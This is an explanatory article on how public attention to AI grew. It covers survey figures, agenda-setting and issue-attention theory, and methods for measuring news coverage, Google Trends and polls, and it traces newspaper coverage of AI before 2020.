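# How AI became a mainstream topic: public attention before and after 2020 and the rise of chatbots

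## What it means for AI to be a mainstream topic

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that otherwise take human intelligence, such as translating a letter or holding a conversation. Newspapers had been writing about it for decades before most people gave it much thought. In 2022, 26% of American adults said they had heard or read a lot about AI. In February 2026, 48% did, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, who surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. (Pew dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026, so the last reading doesn't compare exactly with the first, but the share had already reached 47% a year earlier under the old wording.)

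The share who had heard at least a little about AI, a looser standard, rose much less, from 85% in 2022 to 96% in 2026. AI was therefore either already a mainstream topic in 2022 or has become one since, depending on the standard. Neither standard measures whether these people use AI or care about it.

### Six meanings of "mainstream"

"Mainstream" can mean at least six different things here. *Media salience* is how prominent a subject is in the news, usually measured by the number or share of articles that mention it. *Search interest* is how often people look up a term, relative to all searches. Editors decide what gets covered, but people search out of their own curiosity, so a story can run for weeks without prompting many searches.

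*Public awareness* is the share of people who say in a survey that they have heard of something. *Use* is harder to define. In the February 2026 survey, 51% of adults said they did not use AI chatbots, programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language, while 36% of the same sample said they interact with AI at least several times a day, a broader category that can include AI inside other tools. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that until 2026 its surveys asked whether people had *ever* used a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. Under that wording, someone who tried one for ten minutes in 2023 and never went back counted as a user.

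*Opinion* is what people think of AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025. *Issue importance* is how highly people rank AI among the problems facing their country or the reasons for their vote.

A person can know about AI and have an opinion on it without using it or voting on it. A retired bus driver might hear about AI on the evening news most weeks and distrust it, but never have opened a chatbot. A pollster would count her as aware of AI and as holding an opinion on it, but not as a user. If she votes based on the price of groceries, the candidates' positions on AI won't affect her choice.

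If 96% of adults have heard of AI and 51% don't use chatbots, at least 47% have heard of AI but don't use chatbots. Very few Americans put AI first when pollsters ask what matters most. In a July 2026 voter poll from the news outlet Puck (2026), 2% picked AI from a list as the most important issue facing the country, and 4% put it first or second. The cost of living got 29% and 45%. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, in which people answer in their own words, has no separate category for AI. The nearest one, the advancement of computers and technology, drew 1% in September 2026, when 30% named the government or poor leadership. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about, and AI was not among the answers that reached 4%.

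AI scored low on three quite different questions, so the wording is probably not the cause. Part of the reason may be that the parties have given voters little to choose between. Daniller and colleagues also asked which party people agreed with on twelve policy areas. On AI, 51% of adults said neither, the highest figure for any of the twelve.

AI can carry political weight even when it ranks low among voters' concerns. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports on a discussion of the November 2026 US midterm elections. In that discussion, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI had come last in his post-election polling, at 1% of what drove people's votes. But the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests related to data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI systems run.

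The two results are reasonably compatible. Voters on a ballot measure answer a question about one issue, while respondents to a poll on priorities weigh AI against rent and immigration. The local contests are also weak evidence of national opinion, since they took place only where the question had reached the ballot, and people objected to electricity bills and water use as well as to AI.

### Agenda-setting

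The most influential explanation of how prominence in the news can turn into public concern is *agenda-setting*, the theory that news coverage shapes which subjects people think about more than what they think of them. The political scientist Bernard Cohen had already expressed the idea in 1963, when he wrote that the press often fails to change its readers' opinions but is "stunningly successful" at choosing the subjects they think about.

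McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested this on the 1968 presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, and asked each one which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks they collected the nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes that supplied nearly all of the town's political news. They sorted the stories by subject and prominence, counting a television item as major, for example, if it ran for at least 45 seconds or was one of the three lead stories. For major items, the correlation between the emphasis the media gave the main issues and the emphasis voters gave them was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

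That number deserves some discounting because the paper's tables name only five campaign issues, and a near-perfect correlation is much easier to get with five points than with fifty. McCombs and Shaw also compared one group of voters with one body of news at one moment, which can't show cause and effect. They conceded that the correlations did not prove the effect and asked for later research to match individual people with the news they used.

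McCombs and Shaw replied to two obvious objections. The first was that voters might only be absorbing news about their own side. To check, they compared the priorities of voters who leaned toward a candidate with all the news, and then with news about that candidate's party alone. The match with all the news was closer in 18 of 24 comparisons. The second objection was that voters and journalists might be reacting separately to the same events. McCombs and Shaw thought this implausible because hardly anyone sees a presidential campaign first-hand, so most voters know about its events only through the news. By the University of Colorado's count, researchers have since run hundreds of studies on the theory.

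Agenda-setting theory implies that people should come to rate AI as more important as its share of news coverage grows. Stories about AI could multiply tenfold and still be a small share of the news beside inflation and the White House, and the theory would then give no reason to expect people to rank AI near the top. It also does little to explain why concern about AI rose after 2021, since that is a change in what people think of AI rather than in how important they consider it. The tone of the coverage or people's own experience might explain that rise.

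McCombs and Shaw's reply about shared events is weaker for AI, too. A voter in 1968 could not easily observe the campaign directly, but anyone with a phone can try a chatbot. If news coverage and public awareness both jump after a product launch, the product may have caused both.

### The issue-attention cycle

Agenda-setting leaves open how long attention lasts. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that Americans rarely keep their attention on any domestic problem for long, even when the problem remains unsolved, and that interest usually passes through five stages:

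1. The problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only experts and interest groups worry about it.
2. Some dramatic event alarms the public, and the alarm comes with a cheerful confidence that the country can fix things quickly.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Downs's example was smog, which comes partly from cars that millions of people want to keep driving.
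4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, others would rather not think about it, others are bored, and by then a newer problem has usually arrived.
5. The problem settles into a long stretch of low attention with occasional revivals.

The fifth stage differs from the first because agencies and programmes that began during the burst of interest tend to survive it. Downs thought that problems that had been through the cycle almost always received more attention on average than problems the public had never discovered.

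Downs had no numbers for his issue-attention cycle. Peters and Hogwood (1985) pointed this out in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* and tested the idea using the US government's record of federal bodies created, replaced or abolished between 1933 and 1982, a total of 2,071 events. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks fell during or just after the time of greatest public concern. In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, such as defense and welfare, activity averaged 66% more after the peak decade than before it. So attention fell back only part of the way. This evidence is indirect, because Peters and Hogwood counted government reorganisations by decade, which can't show whether the public loses interest after two years or eight.

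The environment, the case that prompted Downs's article, shows why it matters whether one measures an issue's importance to the public or public opinion about it. When the research organisation Resources for the Future reviewed a decade of polls, it found that pollution had largely disappeared from the "biggest problems" people named unprompted, but support for protecting the environment had held up.

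On Downs's account, the dramatic event for AI would be the launch of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. News coverage and searches should then have jumped, fallen within some years, and settled above where they started. Surveys of awareness are a poor test of this because people who have heard of AI still count as aware after their interest fades. News counts and search interest can fall, so they are better measures for detecting a cycle.

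AI may not fit Downs's cycle, though. He thought that problems which go through it generally hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves. Job losses from AI could plausibly meet the first two conditions, but AI fits the third poorly as long as companies keep releasing new systems that surprise people. AI is also a product, and someone who uses a chatbot at work every day is reminded of it even when it isn't in the news.

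### Chatbots and large language models

Many Americans now associate AI with chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues asked people in the US what technology first comes to mind when they hear the word "AI". About three in ten mentioned chatbots or a particular chatbot brand, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction.

Chatbots existed long before ChatGPT, and many of the older ones followed scripts that programmers had written. Since 2022, chatbots have usually run on a *large language model*, which is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Developers adjust those values by having the model predict the next word across a great deal of text. To write an answer, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. Predicting well across enough text requires learning a lot of grammar and many facts, which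 is how the model can write essays and answer questions.

Predicting text is different from doing what someone asks. Given a question, a model trained only to predict text might continue with a second question, because exam papers look like that. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) explains that users of GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020, had to find wording that would lead the model to the text they wanted.

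OpenAI's researchers got round much of this with human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first trained GPT-3 further on examples of people responding to instructions. Then they had people rank different answers from the model to the same prompt. They trained a second model on these rankings to predict which answers people would prefer, and adjusted GPT-3 towards answers that the second model scored highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

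The resulting models, called InstructGPT, followed explicit constraints in an instruction more reliably. People also generally rated a small InstructGPT model higher than a GPT-3 model many times its size. The two had the same architecture, so the improvement came from the human data. As a result, someone who had never heard of prompting could type a request in plain words and usually get an attempt at what they had asked for.

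### Before, during and after the pandemic

The history of public attention to AI divides fairly naturally into three periods around the COVID-19 pandemic: the years before 2020, the pandemic years 2020 and 2021, and the post-pandemic period from 2022 on, when most countries had lifted their restrictions. The last boundary is a judgement, because the official emergency lasted longer. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it on 30 January 2020, according to CIDRAP's *WHO ends COVID-19 public health emergency, warns of continued health threat*, and ended it after its emergency committee met on 4 May 2023 (WHO, 2023). ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about five months before the emergency formally ended.

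Even so, there is a good case for 2022. When the WHO lifted the emergency, its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the pandemic had been on a downward trend for more than a year, which had let most countries return to life as it was before (Gumbrecht, Howard and McPhillips, *WHO says Covid-19 is no longer a global health emergency*). That dates the turn to the spring of 2022 at the latest, though countries differed.

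Whether ChatGPT came out during the pandemic depends on which end date is used. By the WHO's dates it did, but lockdowns were already over for most people who tried it in its first weeks. Neither date shows whether the pandemic contributed to the rise of chatbots. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and the InstructGPT paper in March 2022, so the technical work overlapped with the pandemic almost from start to finish, and the timing would look the same whether or not the pandemic had any effect.

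## How public attention to AI is measured

To measure how the pandemic or ChatGPT changed public attention to AI, researchers need data collected the same way before and after. They mostly use news archives, Google's published search data, and surveys. News archives and search data record what editors published and what people searched for at the time, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. Surveys can measure what people know and think, but they rely on people's own answers. The methods behind all three have changed since 2019, so an apparent jump in attention is sometimes caused by a change in how it was measured.

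### Counting news articles

Researchers measure media salience by choosing outlets, querying an archive with a search string, cleaning the results, and counting the remaining articles by week or month.

Measurements of news coverage depend on the archive used. LexisNexis sells access to thousands of sources, some going back decades, and universities often subscribe to its academic version, Nexis Uni. Dow Jones sells a similar service called Factiva. Media Cloud, run by two American universities and a non-profit organisation, is free and has collected online news since 2008. Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) report in *Media Cloud 2.0* that it holds more than 1.8 billion stories. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, is also free. It monitors online news around the world and machine-translates 65 languages into English. Its article search goes back only to January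 2017, according to the GDELT Project's *GDELT DOC 2.0 API Debuts*, so it covers just three years before the pandemic. Bermejo and colleagues, who run a rival archive, say that GDELT has problems with duplicates and misclassified items.

News archives can return very different article counts for the same subject. Herrero-Solana (2026) searched for news about a fusion energy project called IFMIF-DONES and found 2,280 records in one licensed press database, MyNews, and 148 in another, ProQuest's Newsstream collection. The absolute number of articles therefore means little outside the archive it came from, but changes over time within one archive are more trustworthy. Researchers don't always seem to consider this. Syracuse University's *Liebler co-authors paper on news content analysis* describes a review of studies from 2015 to 2020 in which Nexis Uni was the most commonly used database and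 researchers rarely justified their choice.

Measures of media attention also depend on which outlets are sampled. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, complained that six of the most comprehensive earlier studies drew mainly on the *New York Times*. They started from a list of the 25 news sites with the most traffic and removed those that require a subscription, which left 18, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*. Their sample is closer to what a large public reads for free, but it would be a worse measure of elite attention because it leaves out the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which politicians and other journalists follow.

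*Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (2026), a study of news in six countries, used a stricter rule. It took the three general-interest national outlets with the most stories in each country's Media Cloud collection, provided that the archive held their stories in at least 80% of weeks, because a gap in the archive looks the same as a drop in coverage. The rule didn't work for Bangladesh, where Media Cloud's collection lacked the leading English-language dailies, so the researchers picked three outlets by hand and built their series from GDELT.

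#### The search string

Searching news archives for "AI" returns many articles that are not about artificial intelligence. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched twelve English-language news organisations on Factiva for "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", from January 2022 to September 2024, and found 48,201 articles. Some mentioned AI only in passing, and others were about unrelated subjects such as Air India. To remove these, Piper and Pearman labelled 100 articles by hand and tested four automatic filters against the labels. The best one asked a language model to name each article's three central topics and kept the article if AI was among them. It scored 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Applied to the full set, it kept 8,924 articles, fewer than one in five.

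In the same archive, the number of articles that mention AI can be five times the number about AI. Either count can measure salience, but a study has to use the same one throughout. The ratio between them may also change over time. Once chatbots were common, a story about school budgets or a film strike could easily mention AI in passing, so the count of mentions would rise faster than the count of stories about AI.

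Some researchers exclude short keywords because they are too generic. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024), which compared Google's results with Media Cloud's, discarded every keyword of three letters or fewer, a rule that would exclude "AI". Searching for "AI" can also miss relevant articles. Ryazanov and colleagues found 209 articles that mentioned ChatGPT but never used the term "AI".

#### Duplicates

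News sites republish the same article under new headlines, and aggregators such as MSN carry other outlets' work. Ryazanov and colleagues retrieved 15,539 articles, then removed 132 that were not in English, 4,827 that were complete or near-complete duplicates, and 4,525 that mentioned AI only outside the body of the article, for example in the page's code. That left 6,055 articles, about 39% of the total.

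The right way to remove duplicate stories depends on what is being measured. *Structural Dependence* removed stories that had the same web address or shared at least 90% of their text, but only within an outlet, so an agency report printed in two newspapers counts twice. This makes sense for measuring what readers saw, since each newspaper has its own readers. Someone measuring how much original reporting journalists did would count the report once.

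#### Counts and shares

When a news archive changes size, the share of its stories that mention AI is a safer measure of attention than the count. Suppose an archive takes in 100,000 stories in one year, of which 1,000 mention AI. The next year its managers add new sources, and it takes in 200,000 stories, of which 2,000 mention AI. The count has doubled, but the share is still 1%, and editors have paid no more attention to AI.

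Media Cloud, one of the main tools for measuring attention to AI, has changed size a lot. Bermejo and colleagues report rapid growth when they added large batches of sources, for example in 2013 and 2017, and an overall decline in the volume of stories since 2022. ChatGPT came out in 2022, so a raw count of stories would tend to understate any rise in AI coverage afterwards. Bermejo and colleagues are not sure what caused the decline, but they suggest that websites may have tightened controls on automated collection because of generative AI, or that fewer sites now publish the feeds Media Cloud uses to find stories.

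AI's share of news stories can be misleading, just as a raw count can. If the sites that block collection are also the ones that write most about AI, both figures will be too low. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. At the peak in late March 2020, almost 75% of stories in top American online outlets mentioned the coronavirus, according to Northeastern University's *Pandemic news coverage is falling, but cases keep rising* (2020), which drew on Media Cloud. If newsrooms published extra stories about the virus and the usual number about AI, AI's share fell that spring although its coverage did not. It therefore helps to see both the count and the share, which Media Cloud's search page reports.

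By default, GDELT reports the share of articles that match a search, because the number of articles published worldwide varies so much from day to day and on weekends and holidays. Its television tool divides news broadcasts into 15-second clips and reports the percentage whose closed captions, which the Internet Archive has collected since 2009, contain the search words. Matching is literal, so a search for "chatbot" misses "chatbots".

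Columbia University's Tow Center used Media Cloud's archive of online news and GDELT's archive of television in *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, published in Columbia Journalism Review. The levels of coverage in the two archives can't be compared, because 1% of articles and 1% of airtime are different quantities, but the dates when coverage starts to rise can be.

### AlgorithmWatch's failed attempt

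Counting articles is much easier than working out what they say. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, tried to analyse European newspapers' coverage of AI and failed, as Kayser-Bril (2024) describes in *We Failed at Analyzing Public Discourse on AI With ChatGPT*. The team wanted to know whether the press gave more space to AI's proven abilities and risks or to speculation about machines that outperform humans at everything, and whether ChatGPT had changed the balance.

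The team paid LexisNexis for access and downloaded every article containing "artificial intelligence" or "algorithm" that nine outlets published in English, Spanish and French between 2013 and 2023, more than 30,000 in all. The download alone took hours of work. The files were word-processor documents with the date and other details mixed into the text. Some articles were unrelated to the search, and many were duplicates.

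They then labelled 150 randomly chosen articles by hand and asked ChatGPT 3.5 to sort the rest the same way. Two categories did not cover the material, so they added four more, for stories about the AI industry, legislation, work, and machines described as if they were people. Labelling by hand was also difficult, because one article might describe a prediction of doom and then explain why it was unlikely. Each new category made the model worse at the original two. Statistically, it performed about as well as anyone could expect from the examples it had, but its labels were not accurate enough to support any conclusion, and the team couldn't work out why it assigned some of them.

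Kayser-Bril blames the data and the shortage of hand-labelled examples more than the model. That seems right, since 150 articles across six categories is an average of 25 each, and those had to cover three languages. The categories may also have been part of the problem. The team began with a firm view that much of the coverage was hype, and people can easily disagree about whether a particular article is hype. Piper and Pearman got usable results from a newer model and only 100 labelled articles, but their filter had the far simpler task of deciding whether an article was about AI.

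Kayser-Bril suggested that plain word counts might have been enough, or that the team should have cut the articles into chunks of a few sentences. Ryazanov and colleagues did something close to the latter by analysing single sentences that mentioned AI.

### What Google Trends computes

Google Trends is a free tool that shows how often people search for something, from 2004 to the present. It doesn't give the number of searches. Google describes two steps. First it divides searches for the term by all searches in the same place and period, which gives a share. Then it rescales the shares in the chosen window so that the highest becomes 100:

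index = 100 × (share in this period ÷ highest share in the window)

Finally, it rounds the result to a whole number. The table applies the formula to invented figures for one month in each of five years. People in this imaginary country make 100 million searches a month, rising to 120 million in the last year.

| Month | Searches for the term | All searches | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
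| Year 1 | 2,000 | 100 million | 0.002% | 0 |
| Year 2 | 6,000 | 100 million | 0.006% | 1 |
| Year 3 | 500,000 | 100 million | 0.5% | 100 |
| Year 4 | 300,000 | 100 million | 0.3% | 60 |
| Year 5 | 330,000 | 120 million | 0.275% | 55 |

Interest tripled between the first year and the second, but on the chart it goes from 0 to 1 and looks flat because the values are scaled to the much larger spike in year 3. Someone who downloaded only the first two years would get 33 and 100 from the same searches, and might report a surge.

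Between years 4 and 5, searches for the term rose by 10% while the index fell from 60 to 55, because searches for everything else grew faster. The Google News Initiative's *Google Trends* lesson for journalists explains that a falling line means a term has become less popular relative to other searches, not necessarily that the number of searches for it has fallen.

Rounding also makes the size of a spike uncertain. An index of 1 stands for anything from 0.5 to 1.5, so a rise from 1 to 100 could be a 67-fold increase or a 200-fold one. (In the table it is 83-fold.) The largest possible ratio between two non-zero readings on a single chart is 100 to 1, or two orders of magnitude. That is too small to support Ryazanov and colleagues' conclusion, from a Trends chart, that interest in AI was several orders of magnitude higher than in the year before ChatGPT.

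*Calibration of Google Trends Time Series* (West, 2020) shows the same problem between terms. Trends compares up to five terms at once and scales them together. When West compared the small Bavarian town of Arnstorf with Munich, Arnstorf's line was zero for the whole of 2019. West instead compares terms in a chain. If term A peaks at 20 when B peaks at 100, and B peaks at 30 when C peaks at 100, then A's peak is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of C's. West discards any comparison where either peak is below 10, since rounding distorts small numbers most. A long enough chain can link terms whose popularity differs too much to compare directly. Munich was about 2% as popular as "facebook", probably the most popular search of all, and Arnstorf about 0.003%.

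#### Noise and breaks in the series

Google computes the index from a sample of searches. It keeps each result for a day and then draws a new sample, so people who download the same series on different days get slightly different numbers. These differences are largest for rarely searched terms, and averaging several downloads reduces them. Google also sets any term below an undisclosed search volume to zero. It adds a little random noise to protect privacy, and warns that an isolated spike in a rarely searched term may be only this noise.

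A more serious problem for this subject is that Google has changed how it collects Google Trends data. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, list changes in 2011, 2016 and 2022, and conclude that data from after January 2022 cannot be compared directly with earlier data. They cite a finding that measured search volumes were higher after that change. ChatGPT appeared ten months later, so comparing the weeks before and after its launch is fairly safe. A comparison of 2019 with 2023 spans the change, so a modest rise between those years could be an artefact, though this is not a plausible explanation for a hundredfold spike.

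Djorno and colleagues also tested how much the flaws matter by using searches about flu to forecast American hospital admissions. Adding the raw Trends data made the forecasts worse than using no search data. After the researchers combined related terms, smoothed out the noise and removed long-term trends, the search data improved the national forecasts by 58%. Removing long-term trends suits flu, which comes back every winter, but it would not help someone studying attention to AI, because the long-term trend is what they want to measure.

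Google (2025) announced a programming interface for Google Trends that keeps the same scale from one request to the next, so a later spike no longer changes the earlier figures. But it covers only the most recent 1,800 days. At the end of 2026, that reaches back to about the start of 2022, which excludes the years before the pandemic and its two worst years.

#### Search terms, topics and the string "AI"

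Google Trends accepts two kinds of query. A *search term* matches searches that contain its words. According to Google's *Compare Trends search terms*, "banana" matches "banana sandwich" but not misspellings, synonyms or plurals. A *topic* is a group of terms for one concept in any language, so the topic London includes "Londres". Google (2013) introduced topics because a term like "rice" could mean the food or Rice University. The Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends* says topics are generally more reliable and advises users never to compare a topic with a search term.

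The search term "AI" would also pick up searches for the artist Ai Weiwei and, in Italy, searches containing the ordinary word "ai", which means "to the". It would miss searches for "artificial intelligence". The Google Trends topic for artificial intelligence avoids most of these problems, though it relies on Google to sort searches by subject. A worldwide chart should therefore use the topic.

"ChatGPT" is a much cleaner search term, but people search for it for different reasons. West notes that the most common Google searches are for well-known websites, from people who want to go there. The index can't separate someone who types "chatgpt" every morning to open the site from someone who has just seen the name on the news. Early searches for a new product therefore probably reflect curiosity, and later ones habit. The index can also miss interest in AI, because Google's figures don't include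 questions people ask chatbots or searches made by Google's own AI features.

Google says that Trends is not a poll. A spike means that many people searched for a term, whatever their reason, so a search made out of fear of AI counts the same as one made out of enthusiasm.

### What surveys can and cannot compare

Surveys are the only one of these measures that can reach people who never search for AI or read about it, but their results depend heavily on the question. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* includes two surveys of Americans from late 2021. The polling company Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and 35% did. Pew asked whether they were more excited or more concerned about the increased use of AI in daily life, and 18% were more excited. Pew also offered the answer "equally concerned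 and excited", which 45% chose. Fewer people take a side when there is a middle option, while questions that ask whether people agree have a different bias, because some people will agree with almost any statement. The samples also differed, so wording may not account for the whole gap. Still, a trend line from the Ipsos figure to a later Pew figure would show a collapse in optimism that might never have happened.

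Introductory text can also affect answers. If an interviewer first explains that AI includes spam filters and shopping recommendations, someone who would have said they had never heard of it may say "a little". The preamble that Pew dropped in 2026 may have had this effect. Pollsters can measure the effect by giving half the sample the old wording and the other half the new wording in the same week.

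Dates can also mislead. The AI Index charted the results of a late-2021 Ipsos survey under 2022, and did the same with Pew's 2021 figure on concern about AI. A reader could therefore mistake data from the year before ChatGPT's launch for data from the year it launched.

Better wording only partly fixes the inaccuracy of self-reported answers. In the Ipsos survey of 19,504 adults in 28 countries, 64% said they had a good understanding of what AI was, but only 50% said they knew which products and services used it. People who don't know which products contain AI can't accurately report how often they use it. Vague wording makes this worse. In an April 2023 Fox News poll of voters, cited by Columbia Journalism Review, about half said they were not very or not at all familiar with programs like ChatGPT, but respondents had to decide for themselves what "familiar" meant.

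Small changes between polls can come from sampling error alone. For a random sample of 1,000 people and a result near 50%, the usual margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. For the change between two such samples, it is about 4.4 points, so a rise from 48% to 51% could easily be chance.

#### Repeated cross-sections and panels

Most polls on AI are *repeated cross-sections*, in which the pollster asks a new sample the same question each time. They track the population well but don't show how individual people change. If 30% of adults use chatbots one year and 40% the next, 10% of adults may have started and nobody stopped, or 25% may have started and 15% stopped. The poll results would be identical, but the two cases would have very different implications for how useful people find chatbots.

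In a *panel survey*, researchers question the same people more than once, so they can tell these cases apart. Panel surveys cost more, and some people drop out, quite possibly those who care least about AI. Being asked about AI every year may also make those who stay pay more attention to it. The word "panel" can mislead, because Pew's respondents are "panelists" only in that Pew recruits them in advance and surveys them on many subjects. The published percentages are still cross-sections unless researchers follow the same individuals from one survey to the next.

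Older survey data of any design are scarce. The 2023 AI Index noted "a paucity of longitudinal survey data" on AI, meaning data that put the same questions to the same groups over long periods. Pew's two series, on concern about AI and on how much people have heard about it, both start after 2020. Later surveys cannot supply pre-pandemic readings, because asking people in 2026 how much they had heard about AI in 2019 would mostly test their memory. The best continuous evidence across 2020 is therefore news coverage and, allowing for the break in 2022, search interest, though neither can show how many people had heard of AI.

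### Matching instruments to questions

| Question | Instrument | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| How prominent was AI in the news? | Share of all articles, from a fixed list of outlets in one archive | Decide between "mentions AI" and "about AI", and check for gaps in the archive |
| How prominent was it on television? | Share of 15-second clips | Compare the timing with online news, and leave the levels alone |
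| When did people suddenly become curious? | Google Trends, using the topic | The height of a spike is only approximate, and it hides what came before |
| Is search interest higher than before 2020? | Google Trends, with several downloads | The series breaks in January 2022, so small rises prove little |
| How many people have heard of AI, or worry about it? | Repeated cross-section | Wording, introduction and answer options must stay the same, and the date must be the date of the interviews |
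| Do people who try chatbots keep using them? | Panel survey | People drop out, and those who stay may not be typical |
| How does AI rank against other problems? | A survey question in which people name problems in their own words, or choose from a list | The two formats give different figures and belong in separate series |
| What do news stories say about AI? | Articles labelled by hand, then a language model for the rest | Test the model against the labels before trusting it, with enough examples in every category |

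## Attention to AI before 2020

There were few repeated surveys before 2020, so the baseline for the later rise in attention comes mostly from newspaper archives. Coverage of AI rose steeply in the 2010s. By 2019, most people in the countries surveyed had heard of AI, but they tended to associate it with robots and the future, and few saw it as a pressing problem.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

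The longest record comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast of Stanford University and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They collected the more than 3 million articles that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016. They then used software to extract every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in total.

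They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read the paragraphs. Three workers rated each paragraph on two five-point scales, one for how closely it related to AI and one for how pessimistic or optimistic it was about AI's future. The workers also used a prepared list to mark any hopes or concerns it expressed, such as better healthcare or losing control of AI. Fast and Horvitz chose paragraphs because workers tend to miss the relevant passage in a full article, and a single sentence may refer to AI only as "it".

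To measure how much the newspaper discussed AI, the researchers dropped the paragraphs that workers rated as unrelated to it, grouped the rest by article, and calculated what share of everything the newspaper published each year was about AI. They counted an article as optimistic if its average rating was above the middle of the scale, and as pessimistic if it was below.

The share of the newspaper's articles that discussed AI began to fall in 1987, at the start of an "AI winter", when companies and investors lost confidence in the field because it had not delivered what was promised. The share reached its lowest point in 1995 and began to rise sharply in late 2009. Over the whole period, there were roughly two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones, and the number of both increased after 2009.

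The data on the volume of coverage are more reliable than the data on its mood. Workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was about AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. The figures for particular fears are even less reliable. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, but that is based on 231 mentions in thirty years, and a mention counted if just one worker marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked the marks for military uses by hand, about a fifth were wrong.

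Fast and Horvitz wrote that they did not know why the newspaper's coverage of AI took off in 2009. They pointed to the revival of neural networks for language and perception, and to a front-page story about a meeting of computer scientists at Asilomar, California, on AI's long-term future. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting. The technical revival seems the better explanation, since one story could hardly have sustained six years of growth, though companies' use of the technology may have mattered as much as the research.

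Fast and Horvitz also looked at the newspaper's article summaries from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, to 1986. Only 40 mentioned AI, the first in 1977. Another 247 mentioned robots, a word that in the 1950s often meant guided missiles.

### The rise after 2014 and the peak in 2018

The *New York Times* series ends in 2016, during the steepest growth. Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed earlier content analyses and dated the start of that growth to between about 2014 and 2016, but many of those analyses share the *New York Times* as a source and so are not fully independent of one another.

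Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched five American dailies for "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to 16 September 2018. They then drew a sample of 399 articles in which each year had the same weight as in the full set, so the sample grows at the same rate as the coverage. The percentages they give for each year's topics imply these numbers:

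| Year | Articles in the sample |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 4 |
| 2010 | 6 |
| 2011 | 6 |
| 2012 | 9 |
| 2013 | 8 |
| 2014 | 10 |
| 2015 | 24 |
| 2016 | 67 |
| 2017 | 123 |
| 2018 (to mid-September) | 142 |

On these figures coverage grew about twelvefold between 2014 and 2017. The *New York Times* supplied most of the articles. (The paper gives a total of 2,485 before sampling, but its counts for the five newspapers add up to 2,211, so the exact size of the set is uncertain.)

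Austrian news followed a similar path, so the rise was probably not peculiar to one American newspaper. Brantner and Saurwein (2021), in *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility*, searched an archive of the main Austrian newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts for robots, algorithms, automation and AI. They found 45,034 articles from 1991 to 2018 and read a random sample of 1,500. Of these, 1,176 actually dealt with one of the four subjects, and 177 of those were about AI. Almost 40% of the AI articles appeared in 2018, and almost three-quarters appeared from 2016 to 2018.

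Ryazanov and colleagues cite the 40% as a share of all mentions of AI since 1991, but the figure is less solid than it sounds. It represents about 70 articles in a sample, and the archive has covered the Austrian media properly only since 2000. However, the archive's growth can't explain the jump, because it took in less material in 2018 than in 2011. Robots were a bigger subject than AI over the whole period, with 666 articles to 177.

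*The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) is the most useful source for the years just before the pandemic because its data run past 2018. It covers 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and two technology publications, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. Each article mentioned AI at least twice in its text, or once in its title or short description. The yearly number of articles nearly quadrupled from 2010 to 2015, peaked in 2018 and then fell. Nguyen and Hekman suggested that this might be a "hype-cycle", like the earlier excitement about big data.

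The fall looks like the decline of interest in Downs's issue-attention cycle, and it began before the COVID-19 pandemic. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the rise, because Nguyen and Hekman give article counts rather than shares of each outlet's output, and their four English-language outlets don't represent the press in general. The other studies end in 2018 or earlier, so they can't be used to check the fall.

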